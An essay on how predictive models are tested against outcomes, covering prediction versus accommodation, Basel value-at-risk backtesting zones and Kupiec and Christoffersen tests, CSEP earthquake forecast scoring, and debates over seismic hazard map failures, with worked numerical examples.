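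Frisch (2014), in *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, rejects both the ban and Steele and Werndl's view that tuning is just a form of hypothesis testing. He defends weak predictivism, the view that prediction has no special value in itself but that successful prediction sometimes supports a model more than accommodation does. He counts model tuning among those cases. CM3 makes this plausible. If all the models being compared contain errors that tuning can hide, they may all fit the past well, and comparing them won't expose the errors. Steele and Werndl would reply that this has nothing to do with using data twice. They could add that splitting the twentieth century in half wouldn't help, since the same errors may cancel in both halves. Both points seem right to the extent that the halves are alike. A later period with much cleaner air would be a better test, because the errors might no longer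 cancel.

### What prediction reveals about the builder

The link between the date of a test and overfitting comes from *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004). Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already known, is a defective method only when the builders fail to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If we know nothing about the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to predict better than Annie's, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed. If both propose the same theory, we learn nothing more from the difference in their methods.

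Hitchcock and Sober also think that the history adds nothing if we can calculate each theory's score on the Akaike criterion. This is the logarithm of the probability that the theory's best setting gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. The flood models show that this needs a proviso:

- constant rate: ln(0.00036) − 1 = −8.9
- separate rate for years ending in 7: ln(0.0625) − 2 = −4.8

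The absurd model gets the better score. The criterion is unreliable with only two floods, but a larger problem is that the penalty covers only the two rates in the finished model, not the other patterns the team could have picked. Someone who has the equations, the data and the score can still be misled if they don't know how the team arrived at the equations.

### Two identical models

Suppose two teams build models of the river, one in 2022 and the other in 2025. Both models use autumn rainfall to estimate the chance of a flood each year, and the two models are identical. Both give 2024 a 40% chance of a flood, compared with 5% for an ordinary year. The river flooded in 2024, after the first team had finished and before the second had started.

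Someone who can inspect both models has no reason to prefer the older one, because the two will make the same forecast for every future year. The first team's success at forecasting in advance is still good evidence for the equations, but both teams share those equations. The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that if it matters how a theory was reached, the same theory could have strong support when one scientist proposes it and weak support when another does. In this case the support is the same, because anyone who knows about both models can count the first model's success as evidence for the second.

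Now suppose only the 2025 model exists. An inspector who has the team's full working notes should check whether and how the team used the 2024 flood to build it. Once the inspector knows this, the model's date adds almost nothing to the assessment. If the team took the effect of rainfall from measurements on other rivers and changed nothing after checking the model against 2024, the flood is use-novel and counts almost as much as it would have for the 2022 team. If the team tried different inputs until one singled out 2024, the flood counts for little and the model needs support from other evidence.

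The philosopher Roger White argues that even fully informed scientists can't be certain how reliable their principles and instruments are. A successful prediction may give them some evidence of this reliability, which a fit to known data doesn't. But this effect is probably small compared with what the notes would show.

An insurer who is offered one of these models without the notes knows only that it gave 2024 eight times the usual risk. Suppose 100 careful teams and 100 careless teams each build a model. If they finish before the flood, 60 of the careful teams' models and 10 of the careless teams' give 2024 a high risk. If they finish afterwards, 90 of the careful teams' models and all 100 of the careless teams' do, because the careless teams adjust their models to fit the flood. A model that gave 2024 a high risk therefore has an 86% chance (60 in 70) of coming from a careful team if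 it was finished before the flood, but only a 47% chance (90 in 190) if it was finished afterwards. These numbers are invented, but the insurer is right to care about the date whenever careless teams can fit a known flood more easily than they can foresee one.

The 86% would be far too high if the vendor had many models on file and advertised only the one that worked. The model's completion date also has to come from a testing centre or another independent record, since a vendor can misstate it.

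In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person correctly calls 99 coin tosses in advance, while another watches the tosses and then recites them. Both predict heads on the hundredth. Most of us would trust the first person more, because nobody guesses 99 tosses by luck, so that person must have some method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the coin strictly alternated between tails and heads. The difference in trust then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and judge it directly. Whether a model was built before or after the events it fits matters most to people who can't judge the model directly, as is often the case for buyers of commercial catastrophe models.

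### When the river itself has changed

We have assumed so far that later events come from the same process as earlier ones. Suppose a new suburb was built beside the river in 2023, and rain that fields used to soak up now runs off roofs and roads. The 2024 flood would then have happened under runoff conditions that the original team had not modelled.

Steele and Werndl, following the philosopher Wendy Parker, argue that scientists can confirm only that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, not the model itself. One of their examples is a model that is adequate for predicting changes in average surface temperature to within 0.5 degrees over the next fifty years, under a given emission scenario. Because the claim of adequacy includes that scenario, it may still be true if emissions take a different path and the prediction is wrong, even though people who relied on the forecast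 will have planned for the wrong temperatures.

Whether the 2024 flood is a fair test of the flood model also depends on the question. If the team claimed that the yearly chance was 5% with the land as it was in 2022, the test is unfair, because the flood happened under other conditions. If the town is deciding whether to keep using the model to set the height of its levee, the test is fair, because the suburb will still be there. Success under changed conditions needs the same caution. If the original 5% was too high and the suburb then raised the true chance to 5%, the model would start to do well for a reason unrelated to its quality in 2022.

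When conditions change, later events also have value regardless of whether anyone could have fitted the model to them. Steele and Werndl point out that if the future behaves independently of the past, past data can neither calibrate a model of the future nor confirm it. Holding back part of the past for testing doesn't help, because the held-back years also come from the old conditions. Some climate scientists, including David Stainforth and his colleagues, think this applies to long-range climate forecasts, while others think past temperatures still constrain future ones. To the extent that Stainforth is right, only events under the new conditions can show whether a model works in those conditions.

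Modellers can blame almost any failure on changed conditions, since some feature of a river's surroundings is always changing. A team that states on the freeze date which changes would void its forecast can fairly set aside a flood that follows one of them. If it first cites a change, such as a new suburb, after the flood, it is adjusting its claim to fit an event it already knows about.

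## How forecasts are scored against what happened

Probabilities are harder to compare with what happened than plain predictions are. If a model gives a bad outcome a 1% chance and the outcome occurs, the model may still be right. Only a long run of outcomes can show whether the 1% was accurate, and banks have longer runs than almost anyone else.

### Counting a bank's bad days

A bank's losses should exceed its daily value-at-risk on 1% of days, so a correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 trading days, or about a year. If the exceptions are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k of them:

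P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

For k = 0, the formula gives 0.99^250, or 8.1%. For k = 5, there are about 7.8 billion ways to choose the five bad days, and the probability is 6.7%. The probabilities of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* sorts banks into three zones by this count. The multiplier in the table scales up the capital requirement from the bank's own model. The last three columns give the chance of landing in each zone with a correct model and with two models that understate the risk. These figures come from the binomial tables in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

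| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | True rate 1% (correct) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88, 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | less than 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

If the model's own figure is $100 million, the requirement is about $150 million in the green zone, $170 million after five exceptions and $200 million after ten. In the red zone the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. The first increase in the multiplier, from 1.50 to 1.70, is 13% because five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2%. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 13% larger than the loss exceeded on 2%. The Committee acknowledges that real trading losses have fatter tails, which would justify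 a larger increase.

These numbers come from the January 2023 version of the standard, in which the Basel Committee left the probability tables unchanged. Many banks still work under an older scale. In the UK's copy of the EU rules, the article headed *Regulatory back testing and multiplication factors* sets a multiplier of at least 3 and adds 0.40 for five exceptions, rising to 1.00 for ten. The penalties are proportionally almost the same, since going from 3 to 3.4 is also a 13% increase. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the new rules take effect in the EU on 1 January 2027, and the UK should apply the part on internal models from 2028. Canada and Japan already have them, and the United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a start date.

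### How often the count catches a bad model

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong by a stated amount. If losses exceed a bank's estimate on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank stays in the green zone 44% of the time. A test that rejects the model after five or more exceptions therefore has a power of only 56% against this error. If the true rate is 3%, the power is 87%.

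The Committee chose an amber zone because no single limit keeps both kinds of error low. Flagging models with four or more exceptions would catch 74% of those with a 2% exception rate, but also 24% of correct models. Raising the threshold to seven would reduce the share of correct models flagged to 1.4%, but 76% of the models with a 2% rate would pass.

Five exceptions are therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is wrong. They are 2.6 times as likely if the true exception rate is 2% as if it is 1% (17.7% against 6.7%). If a supervisor believed beforehand that one bank in five had a model with a 2% rate and the rest had correct models, five exceptions at a bank should raise the supervisor's probability that its model has the 2% rate from 20% to about 40%. That is a reason to ask questions, but hardly a strong enough one to reject the model.

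More data would make the test much more reliable. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, a correct model produces ten exceptions on average, and a model with a 2% exception rate produces 20. If the supervisor rejected any model with 15 or more, it would reject about 8% of correct models and about 90% of the 2% models. But the bank will have changed its positions and probably its model during those four years, so the supervisor would be averaging over several models. This trade-off between having more data and testing a single model is much worse in fields with rarer events.

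In practice the chance of a false alarm is a little higher than 10.8%. Banks count exceptions twice, once using the actual result and once using a hypothetical result that assumes the previous day's positions stayed unchanged, and the larger count decides the zone. A day on which the bank cannot produce one of the figures also counts as an exception.

The Committee is more lenient with a single trading desk. The desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in a year. A correct model will almost never exceed the limit of 12, but a model with a true exception rate of 5%, five times the intended 1%, has about a 52% chance of staying within it.

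### Too many exceptions, or too close together

The Basel zones penalise only models that understate risk. The standard statistical version, which goes back to Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, works in both directions. It compares the probability of the observed count under the model's rate, p, with its probability under the rate that fits best, which is the number of exceptions x divided by the number of days n:

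LR = 2 × ln { [(x/n)^x × (1 − x/n)^(n − x)] / [p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)] }

With enough data, a correct model gives an LR above 3.84 about 5% of the time. For 250 days and p = 1%, the results are:

- no exceptions: 5.03
- five exceptions: 1.96
- six exceptions: 3.56
- seven exceptions: 5.50

The test therefore accepts one to six exceptions and rejects zero, because a model with no exceptions in a year is probably too cautious. A supervisor may not mind that, but the bank is holding capital it doesn't need. The 5% significance level is only approximate with so few exceptions. A correct model has none in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test wrongly rejects it 9.5% of the time. The test's power against a true exception rate of 2% is just 24%, less than half that of the Basel boundary, partly because most of its false alarms occur in years with no exceptions.

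Neither method uses the dates of the exceptions. A bank with four exceptions in one week is in the same green zone as a bank with four spread across the year, although the first bank's model probably reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. The economist Peter Christoffersen proposed a test for such clustering in 1998. It compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after an ordinary day. If the model is working, the two should be equal.

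Suppose the four exceptions fall on consecutive days. Three of the four days that follow an exception are then also exceptions, a rate of 75%, compared with one of the 245 days that follow an ordinary day, a rate of 0.4%. Christoffersen's test uses the same kind of likelihood ratio as Kupiec's to compare these two separate rates with a single rate for all days. Here LR is 23.5, far above the threshold of 3.84. If the four exceptions are months apart, LR is 0.13. Risk managers often add Christoffersen's ratio to Kupiec's and compare the sum with 5.99 to test the number and timing of exceptions together.

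The test compares only neighbouring days, so it misses clusters in which no two exceptions fall on consecutive days. Exceptions on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and the following Tuesday also give 0.13, the same as exceptions months apart. Clustering also makes the binomial tables unreliable, because they assume that exceptions are independent. Exceptions cluster in a crisis, as they did in the spring of 2020, when supervisors excused some of them.

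All of these tests count a loss one dollar over the estimate the same as a loss that ruins the bank, so a model can have the right number of exceptions and still badly underestimate their size. This matters more under the new rules, because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision now bases capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, while the backtest still checks value-at-risk.

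### Scoring an earthquake forecast

CSEP's forecasts give an expected number of earthquakes for each cell of a map. The simplest check, the N-test, adds up the cells and compares the total with the number of earthquakes that occurred. If the forecast total is 20 and earthquakes occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives a 2.1% chance of 11 or fewer and a 2.2% chance of 30 or more. A tester who allows up to a 2.5% chance of wrongly rejecting the forecast on each side therefore accepts any count from 12 to 29. If the true rate is 30, the forecast is a third too low, but the test will reject it only about 52% of the time.

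A forecast with the right total can still put every earthquake in the wrong place. To check the locations as well, testers use the likelihood, the probability that the forecast gave to what was observed. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer, in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, give its logarithm in a form that makes the trade-off clear:

log-likelihood = (sum of the logarithms of the forecast rate at each earthquake) − (total number of earthquakes forecast)

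A forecaster scores well on the first term by giving high rates to the places where earthquakes then strike. The second term prevents a forecaster from getting a high score just by raising the rate everywhere.

The number has little meaning until someone compares it with the score of a benchmark, a simple rival forecast. Take a region of ten cells, with a benchmark that expects one earthquake in each. A new forecast expects 5.5 in a cell with a known fault and 0.5 in each of the other nine. Both total ten, so the second term cancels out. Ten earthquakes then occur, six of them in the fault cell:

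- gain from the six earthquakes in the fault cell: 6 × ln(5.5/1) = 10.23
- loss from the four elsewhere: 4 × ln(0.5/1) = −2.77
- total: 7.46, or 0.75 per earthquake

The last figure is the information gain per earthquake, the score used for the California hybrids. A gain of 0.75 means that the new forecast made the record about 2.1 times as probable per earthquake as the benchmark did (e^0.75). With only two earthquakes in the fault cell, the gain would have been −0.21. Doubling all the new rates would add 6.93 through the first term and subtract 10 through the second, which would lower the gain to 0.44. A forecast with rates of zero in the other nine cells would score minus infinity if even one earthquake occurred in them.

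Ten earthquakes are too few to establish that the model's gain of 0.75 is real. The six hits each contribute 1.70 and the four misses −0.69. With so much scatter, a standard t-test gives a 95% range from −0.14 to 1.63, so the true gain could be zero.

The gain also depends heavily on the benchmark, so a modeller who can choose the benchmark has a good deal of control over the reported gain. Suppose the benchmark is instead a smoothed map of past earthquakes, with four expected earthquakes in the fault cell and two-thirds of an earthquake in each of the others. The gain then falls from 0.75 to 0.08 for the same forecast and the same earthquakes. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer call the uniform map "silly" and easy to beat. They suggest using ETAS instead, a family of models in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. But they add that ETAS comes in many versions, and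 nobody has settled which one should be the standard.

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer's more basic objection is that the likelihood score gives a well-placed magnitude 3 earthquake as much weight as a well-placed magnitude 7, although planners and engineers care far more about the second. They propose instead dividing the average rate the model gave at the times and places of the largest 5% of earthquakes by its average rate everywhere. A model that spreads its earthquakes evenly scores about 1. This ratio rewards models for forecasting the large earthquakes that matter most, but it discards 95% of the data. A modeller could also raise it by concentrating the forecast in a few places, because it lacks the likelihood score's penalty for giving a zero rate where an earthquake occurs. It could therefore only supplement the likelihood score.

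Schoenberg and Schorlemmer warn against dividing the map too finely. CSEP's global experiment used the same cell size as its regional experiments, so it had more than 6.4 million cells. With only a handful of earthquakes across so many cells, they say, the tests have little or no statistical power. They recommend large cells where earthquakes are rare and small cells where earthquakes are common.

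### Two measures for a hazard map

A hazard map gives a level of shaking for each site and the chance of exceeding it, so neither the N-test nor the likelihood score applies to it directly. Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2014), in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake Hazard Map Performance*, compare several ways to score one against the strongest shaking recorded at each site. Two are basic:

- Exceedance measure: the gap between the share of sites where shaking passed the mapped level and the share the map predicted. A perfect score is 0.
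- Squared misfit: the difference between the mapped level and the strongest shaking at each site, squared and averaged over all sites. Lower is better.

The two measures can favor different maps. In one invented pair, both maps are designed so that shaking should exceed the mapped level at 10% of sites. On the first map, shaking exceeds that level at exactly 10% of sites, but the squared misfit is 135. On the second, shaking exceeds it at 20% of sites, twice as many as intended, but the squared misfit is only 25. A typical error (the square root of the misfit) is about 12 units of shaking on the first map and 5 on the second. The first map has the right number of exceedances, but some sites shook far harder than mapped and others far less. Stein and colleagues consider the second map better in many ways, and an engineer using it would have faced fewer large errors.

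Choosing maps by squared misfit alone, however, would lead to levels that are much too low for a building code. A level with a 10% chance of exceedance should be higher than the shaking at nine sites out of ten. Suppose the strongest shaking in 50 years is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 at every site. The correct map has a level of 90 everywhere and a squared misfit of about 2,430. A map with a level of 50 everywhere has a misfit of only about 830, but the shaking exceeds that level at half the sites. Stein and colleagues suggest variants that penalise underprediction more than overprediction, or give more weight to places with more people and property. These reduce the problem, but someone has to choose the weights.

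One test of both measures used 800 sites in Italy and historical records of shaking that cover about 2,200 years. The hazard map shows the level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which is a return period of 2,475 years. The chance of exceeding that level at any one site over 2,200 years is 1 − e^(−2200/2475), or 58.9%, so about 471 sites should have had stronger shaking than mapped, but only two did. The exceedance measure is 0.586, close to the worst score possible for this map.

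The map's hazard estimates may well be too high, but Stein and colleagues think the mismatch is more likely due to old chronicles missing many earthquakes. The map's makers knew about these earthquakes, so this test is a hindcast, and it differs from most hindcasts mainly because the map failed.

Even 800 sites can provide little evidence, because one earthquake shakes many sites at once and their results are therefore correlated. If the sites were independent, a shortfall this large would be practically impossible by chance. If the average correlation between pairs of sites were 0.36, the probability would be 4.7%, and at 0.37 the shortfall would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. With a correlation of 0.36, the 800 sites carry about as much information as 800/(1 + 799 × 0.36), or 2.8, independent ones. Stein and colleagues chose 0.36 for illustration and did not estimate it.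 It seems high for sites scattered from the Alps to Sicily, but the example shows why data from many sites can't make up for having few earthquakes.

Either measure can also be turned into a skill score, which is one minus the map's score divided by that of a reference map. A second map of Italy, built from the largest plausible earthquakes without probabilities, has a squared misfit of 23.7, against 27.2 for the first. With the first map as the reference, the second map's skill is 1 − 23.7/27.2, or 13%. Nobody can calculate the second map's exceedance measure, because its makers never stated how often shaking should exceed the mapped level.

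### 81 hits out of 93

Some forecasters mark zones as dangerous without giving a probability. *The contribution of pattern recognition of seismic and morphostructural data to seismic hazard assessment* (Peresan, Gorshkov and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for finding nodes, the places where boundaries between blocks of the Earth's crust intersect. The method sorts nodes into those that can produce a strong earthquake and those that can't. Researchers have published maps of these nodes for many regions since 1972. Eleven of those regions later had strong earthquakes, 93 in total. Of these, 81 struck in nodes marked as dangerous, four in nodes marked as safe and eight outside any node.

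The hit rate is 87%, and the earthquakes all happened after the maps were made, so the zones could not have been drawn to fit them. Peresan and colleagues take this as support for the method's reliability and statistical significance. But they do not report alongside it what share of the territory the zones cover, and the hit rate means little without that figure, because a map that marked the whole region would have a hit rate of 100%.

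If earthquakes were equally likely everywhere, the share of territory marked would also be the expected hit rate of a map drawn at random:

| Share of territory marked | Hits expected by chance, out of 93 | Chance of 81 or more hits | Hit rate divided by share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | practically zero | 2.9 |
| 60% | 56 | less than one in a million | 1.5 |
| 80% | 74 | about 5% | 1.1 |
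| 87% | 81 | more than half | 1.0 |

The same 81 hits could therefore be strong evidence of skill or no evidence at all, depending on the share of nodes marked. That share can be large, as in a study of the Po plain in northern Italy. Peresan and colleagues identified 60 nodes there, each a circle with a radius of 20 kilometres. The circles' areas add up to about 75,000 square kilometres, while the whole plain covers roughly 46,000, so the circles overlap heavily. The researchers tested several ways of choosing which nodes to mark against 18 past earthquakes. One version marked 53% of the nodes and caught all 18 earthquakes. Another marked 62% and caught only eight, when random marking would be expected to catch 11.

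That last version, which scored worst, used criteria developed for lowland Spain and Portugal. The criteria for the others came at least partly from the Po plain's own earthquakes, so the last version was the only one for which the 18 earthquakes were out-of-sample. With so few earthquakes, a score this poor could happen by chance about one time in ten, but it is still a reason not to read much into the score of 18 out of 18.

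Even the share of territory is too easy a benchmark to beat, because earthquakes aren't equally likely everywhere. A map that simply marks mountain ranges and leaves out stable plains will do better than random marking. A fairer comparison weights each piece of land by its past earthquake activity. Of the 81 hits, 53 were in nodes with a known earlier strong earthquake, so a list of those places would have covered at least 57% of the 93 earthquakes. The other 28 hits are more informative because their nodes would not have been on such a list. To credit the method with them, someone would have to mark an equal area around the sites of smaller past earthquakes and count how many of the 28 fall inside it.

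## What a single rare event can show

A bank has 250 results a year to test its model against, and the California forecasts had 40 earthquakes in a decade. People testing models of rarer dangers may see one event in a career, or none. If that event comes soon after a team finishes a model that gave it a very low probability, the team can say that unlikely things happen, and critics can say that the model was wrong. Often neither side can prove its case, but both can work out how much the event should change their confidence in the model.

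### One flood in 15 years

Suppose two teams have modelled a flood high enough to reach the town's hospital. Model A gives it a return period of 500 years and model B gives it 100. Within 15 years of the freeze date, the river reaches the hospital. The Poisson formula gives the chance of at least one such flood in that time:

- model A: 1 − e^(−15/500) = 3.0%
- model B: 1 − e^(−15/100) = 13.9%

The flood was 4.7 times as probable under B as under A, so it favors B by 4.7 to 1. The probability of 15 years without a flood was 97.0% under A and 86.1% under B, so that outcome would have favored A by only 1.13 to 1. It would take about 194 years without a flood to favor A as strongly as the one flood favors B.

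The comparison is still fair to A. If A is right, 97% of 15-year periods will support it slightly, and the other 3% will count against it more heavily.

The ratio determines how far to move from an earlier opinion, so people who start in different places end up in different places:

| Probability of A beforehand | After a flood within 15 years | After 15 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 91% (10 to 1 for A) | 68% | 92% |
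| 50% | 18% | 53% |
| 9% (10 to 1 for B) | 2% | 10% |

A hydrologist might start with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of A because old river sediments contain few traces of such floods. After the flood, she should still think A more likely, while someone who started with no opinion should now think B much more likely. The town could sensibly raise its levee even if it shares the hydrologist's view, because she now gives B a 32% chance of being right.

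A low probability counts against a model only if some plausible rival gave the event a higher one, so A shouldn't be rejected simply because 3.0% is below the usual 5% significance level. If the only serious alternative were a return period of 400 years, the flood would have had a 3.7% chance under it and would favor it over A by just 1.2 to 1. B's yearly rate is five times A's, so a single flood can't favor B by more than 5 to 1, even if it comes a week after the freeze date.

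### Bad maps or bad luck

Seismologists have argued over what a single rare earthquake shows about a hazard map. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) followed the Wenchuan, Haiti and Tohoku earthquakes, which all caused far stronger shaking than the maps showed. At Wenchuan, the mapped shaking, which had a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, was less than 16% of the acceleration of gravity, too weak to do much damage to buildings. Japan's 2010 map gave some of the areas that the Tohoku earthquake struck less than a 0.1% chance of damaging shaking in 30 years, equivalent to at most once in 30,000 years, and the earthquake came within two years of the map.

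They blamed short earthquake records and the assumptions mapmakers used to fill the gaps. The map for Haiti, for example, relied on recent earthquakes, although GPS measurements showed strain building up across the fault.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, answered an earlier version of this criticism by objecting that the critics had confused where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground is likely to shake. The critics' main evidence was a map of the chance of strong shaking in Japan in the 30 years from January 2010, marked with the earthquakes since 1979 that had killed ten or more people. The comparison is awkward because most of those earthquakes came before the 30 years began, and deaths depend on buildings and tsunamis as well as on shaking.

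Frankel (2013) also defended the maps in *Comment on “Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it”*. According to Stein and colleagues' paper on scoring hazard maps, Frankel, like Hanks and his co-authors, argued that the earthquakes were low-probability events of a kind that the maps allow for.

The defence is fairly convincing for Wenchuan. If a fault produces a great earthquake every 3,000 years on average, the chance of one in 50 years is 1.7%. A map of the shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years can therefore show low hazard along that fault and still be correct. The GPS data are consistent with long gaps between great earthquakes. They showed 1 to 3 millimetres of movement a year, and at that rate the fault would take 500 to 1,000 years to store enough strain for a magnitude 7 earthquake and longer for a larger one.

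In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) simulated many histories of shaking and compared them with a map made from the same assumptions, so that the map was correct by construction. On average the shaking agreed with the map, but single histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes shook the ground much harder than the mapped level. Shaking far above the mapped level, as in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, can therefore occur even when a map is correct, though the simulations can't show whether the real maps are correct.

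Stein and his co-authors had two main replies. One was that mapmakers usually raise the hazard on their maps after such an earthquake, which makes little sense if they think it was only bad luck. The group compared this to a lottery, where the operators don't change the odds just because somebody wins.

Lottery operators, however, know the odds because they designed the game. Nobody knows the true rate of great earthquakes on a fault, so a mapmaker should raise the estimate somewhat even after an event that the old map allowed, just as the hydrologist moved from 91% to 68%. Stein and colleagues come close to conceding this in their example of a coin that lands heads four times in a row, which shouldn't change anyone's mind if they have good reason to trust the coin, but should if a magician is tossing it.

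They also replied that there had been too many of these surprises to dismiss as bad luck. Stein and Friedrich (2014) add the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, which shook the ground harder than the New Zealand map predicted for the next 10,000 years. But that earthquake was an aftershock, and if the mapmakers removed aftershocks from their data, as the USGS does, their map made no prediction about it.

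Tohoku is the hardest case to explain as bad luck because the mapmakers had not accounted for a magnitude 9 earthquake there, as Fujiwara, Morikawa and Okumura confirm. Geologists had already found deposits from a huge tsunami in the year 869, which might have suggested a rate of about one in 1,000 years. In the areas where the map gave a rate of one in 30,000 years, a two-year period with such an earthquake is about 30 times as likely under the higher rate. This is strong evidence for the higher rate in those areas, provided that the critics didn't choose them because the map had done badly there.

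### The places that didn't shake

The critics chose their cases partly for that reason. Suppose a correct map covers 100 independent sites, each with a 10% chance that shaking will exceed the mapped level within 50 years. On average, this will happen at 10 sites, and about 95% of the time the number will be between 5 and 16. The chance that it will happen at none of them is less than one in 30,000.

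A critic who reports one exceedance from among the 100 sites has given almost no evidence against the map. At least one exceedance is practically certain whether the true chance at each site is 10% or 20%, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. The full count is far more informative. Twenty exceedances would favor the 20% rate by about 85 to 1, and ten would favor the 10% rate by about 39 to 1.

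Stein, Geller and Liu cite a study of large earthquakes since 1999 that often found stronger shaking than a global hazard map had shown, but they note that the study is biased against the map because it leaves out places with little or no shaking. *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased* describes the same selection problem with timing. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had occurred at a record rate since about 2004, but most random sequences also contain features that look improbable when picked out afterwards.

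*NDSHA* (Panza, 2017) compares the official Italian map of 2004 with the shaking in three recent earthquake sequences. It also gives figures from a rival map made with Panza's own method, which calculates the shaking from the largest credible earthquakes without estimating how often they occur. All figures are fractions of the acceleration of gravity.

| Earthquakes | Official map (475-year level) | Recorded | Panza's method |
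|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila, 2009 | 0.250–0.275 | over 0.35 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Emilia, 2012 | under 0.175 | over 0.25 | 0.20–0.35 |
| Central Italy, 2016 | 0.250–0.275 | over 0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |

L'Aquila had about a 1% chance of exceeding its mapped level in the first five years. If someone had singled out the city in 2004, the result would be striking. But if Italy contains 100 independent places, the chance that at least one would exceed its level by 2009 was 65%.

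The chance of three or more exceedances in the 12 years to 2016 depends even more on the number of independent places. It is about 46% with 100 places and 1.3% with 20. The three cases can't show which number is closer to the truth, and L'Aquila and the 2016 earthquakes were close enough together in the Apennines that they may not count as two separate results.

Panza's map did better on all three, but its high values and wide ranges made that easier. The values are higher because he intends them as a ceiling that shaking shouldn't exceed, and the top of each range is about twice the bottom. A map that showed 0.6 for the whole country would also have passed. He is right that his method is easier to test, because a single earthquake with shaking well above the ceiling would refute it, whereas a single exceedance of a probabilistic map can be put down to bad luck. But an engineer can't learn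 from his map whether to expect the shaking once in 500 years or once in 50,000.

A fairer test also counts the places where shaking stayed below the mapped level. *Territorial exceedance of probabilistic seismic hazard from ShakeMap data* describes how to estimate the share of Italy where shaking has exceeded that level.

Even a long, nationwide record may not show which hazard map is better, because the ranking can depend on the measure used. *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps* uses 510 years of shaking records from across Japan. The national maps did worse than maps with uniform or randomly shuffled hazard when judged by the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level, but better when judged by the squared difference between mapped and observed shaking.

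Selection weakens the Tohoku case less than it weakens the others. If damaging shaking occurs once in 30,000 years on average, the chance of it within two years is 0.007% for one area. A critic choosing from 100 independent areas would have a 0.7% chance of finding at least one such case, and a critic choosing from 1,000 would have a 6% chance. Either search would easily turn up an event that had a 10% chance in each area.

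### Pooling many regions

Data from 20 rivers might distinguish a 500-year flood from a 100-year one even if data from a single river can't. Page (2025), in *At the Testing Frontier*, calls this "trading space for time". She warns that the rates of large earthquakes, which matter most to society, are largely untestable over short periods in a single region.

On one river, a tester could reject model A if there is any flood in 15 years. The chance of wrongly rejecting it is 3.0%, and the power against model B is only 14%. Pooling gives much higher power for a similar risk of error:

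| Rivers watched for 15 years | Floods needed to reject A | Chance of rejecting A if A is right | Chance of rejecting A if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 20 | 3 | 2.3% | 58% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.9% | 87% |

These figures assume that the rivers flood independently and that the same model is right for all of them. If one storm can flood several rivers, 20 rivers provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would, as with the 800 Italian sites. If the model's estimates are too low for half of the rivers and too high for the rest, the errors may cancel in the total, and the model will then pass the test despite being wrong for every river.

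Pooling also can't correct an error that affects every region. In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) compared hazard models for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France with records of past shaking. All five regions' models appeared to predict stronger shaking than people had observed. Independent teams had built the models and collected the records, so this looked like good evidence of a common fault in the method.

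Much of the gap came from how the maps were compared with the records. Hazard maps give shaking in physical units such as acceleration, while historical records use intensity, a scale based on effects such as cracked walls and fallen chimneys. Everyone had converted one to the other with the usual equations, which work poorly for very strong shaking. The same problem may explain part of the large mismatch between the Italian map and 2,200 years of historical records.

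Stein was one of the researchers, and the result changed his view. The university's announcement, *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024), quotes him as saying there now seems to be "no fundamental problem" with the maps, although some may be poor for particular areas. The result removes evidence that the maps predict too much shaking, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Tohoku, where the map predicted too little.

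Some critics reject probabilistic seismic hazard analysis itself. In *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) argue that nobody has ever validated the method by objective testing and that many test sets are too small to have real power. Small test sets also limit what critics can conclude, because a test with little power can't reliably show whether a map is good or bad.

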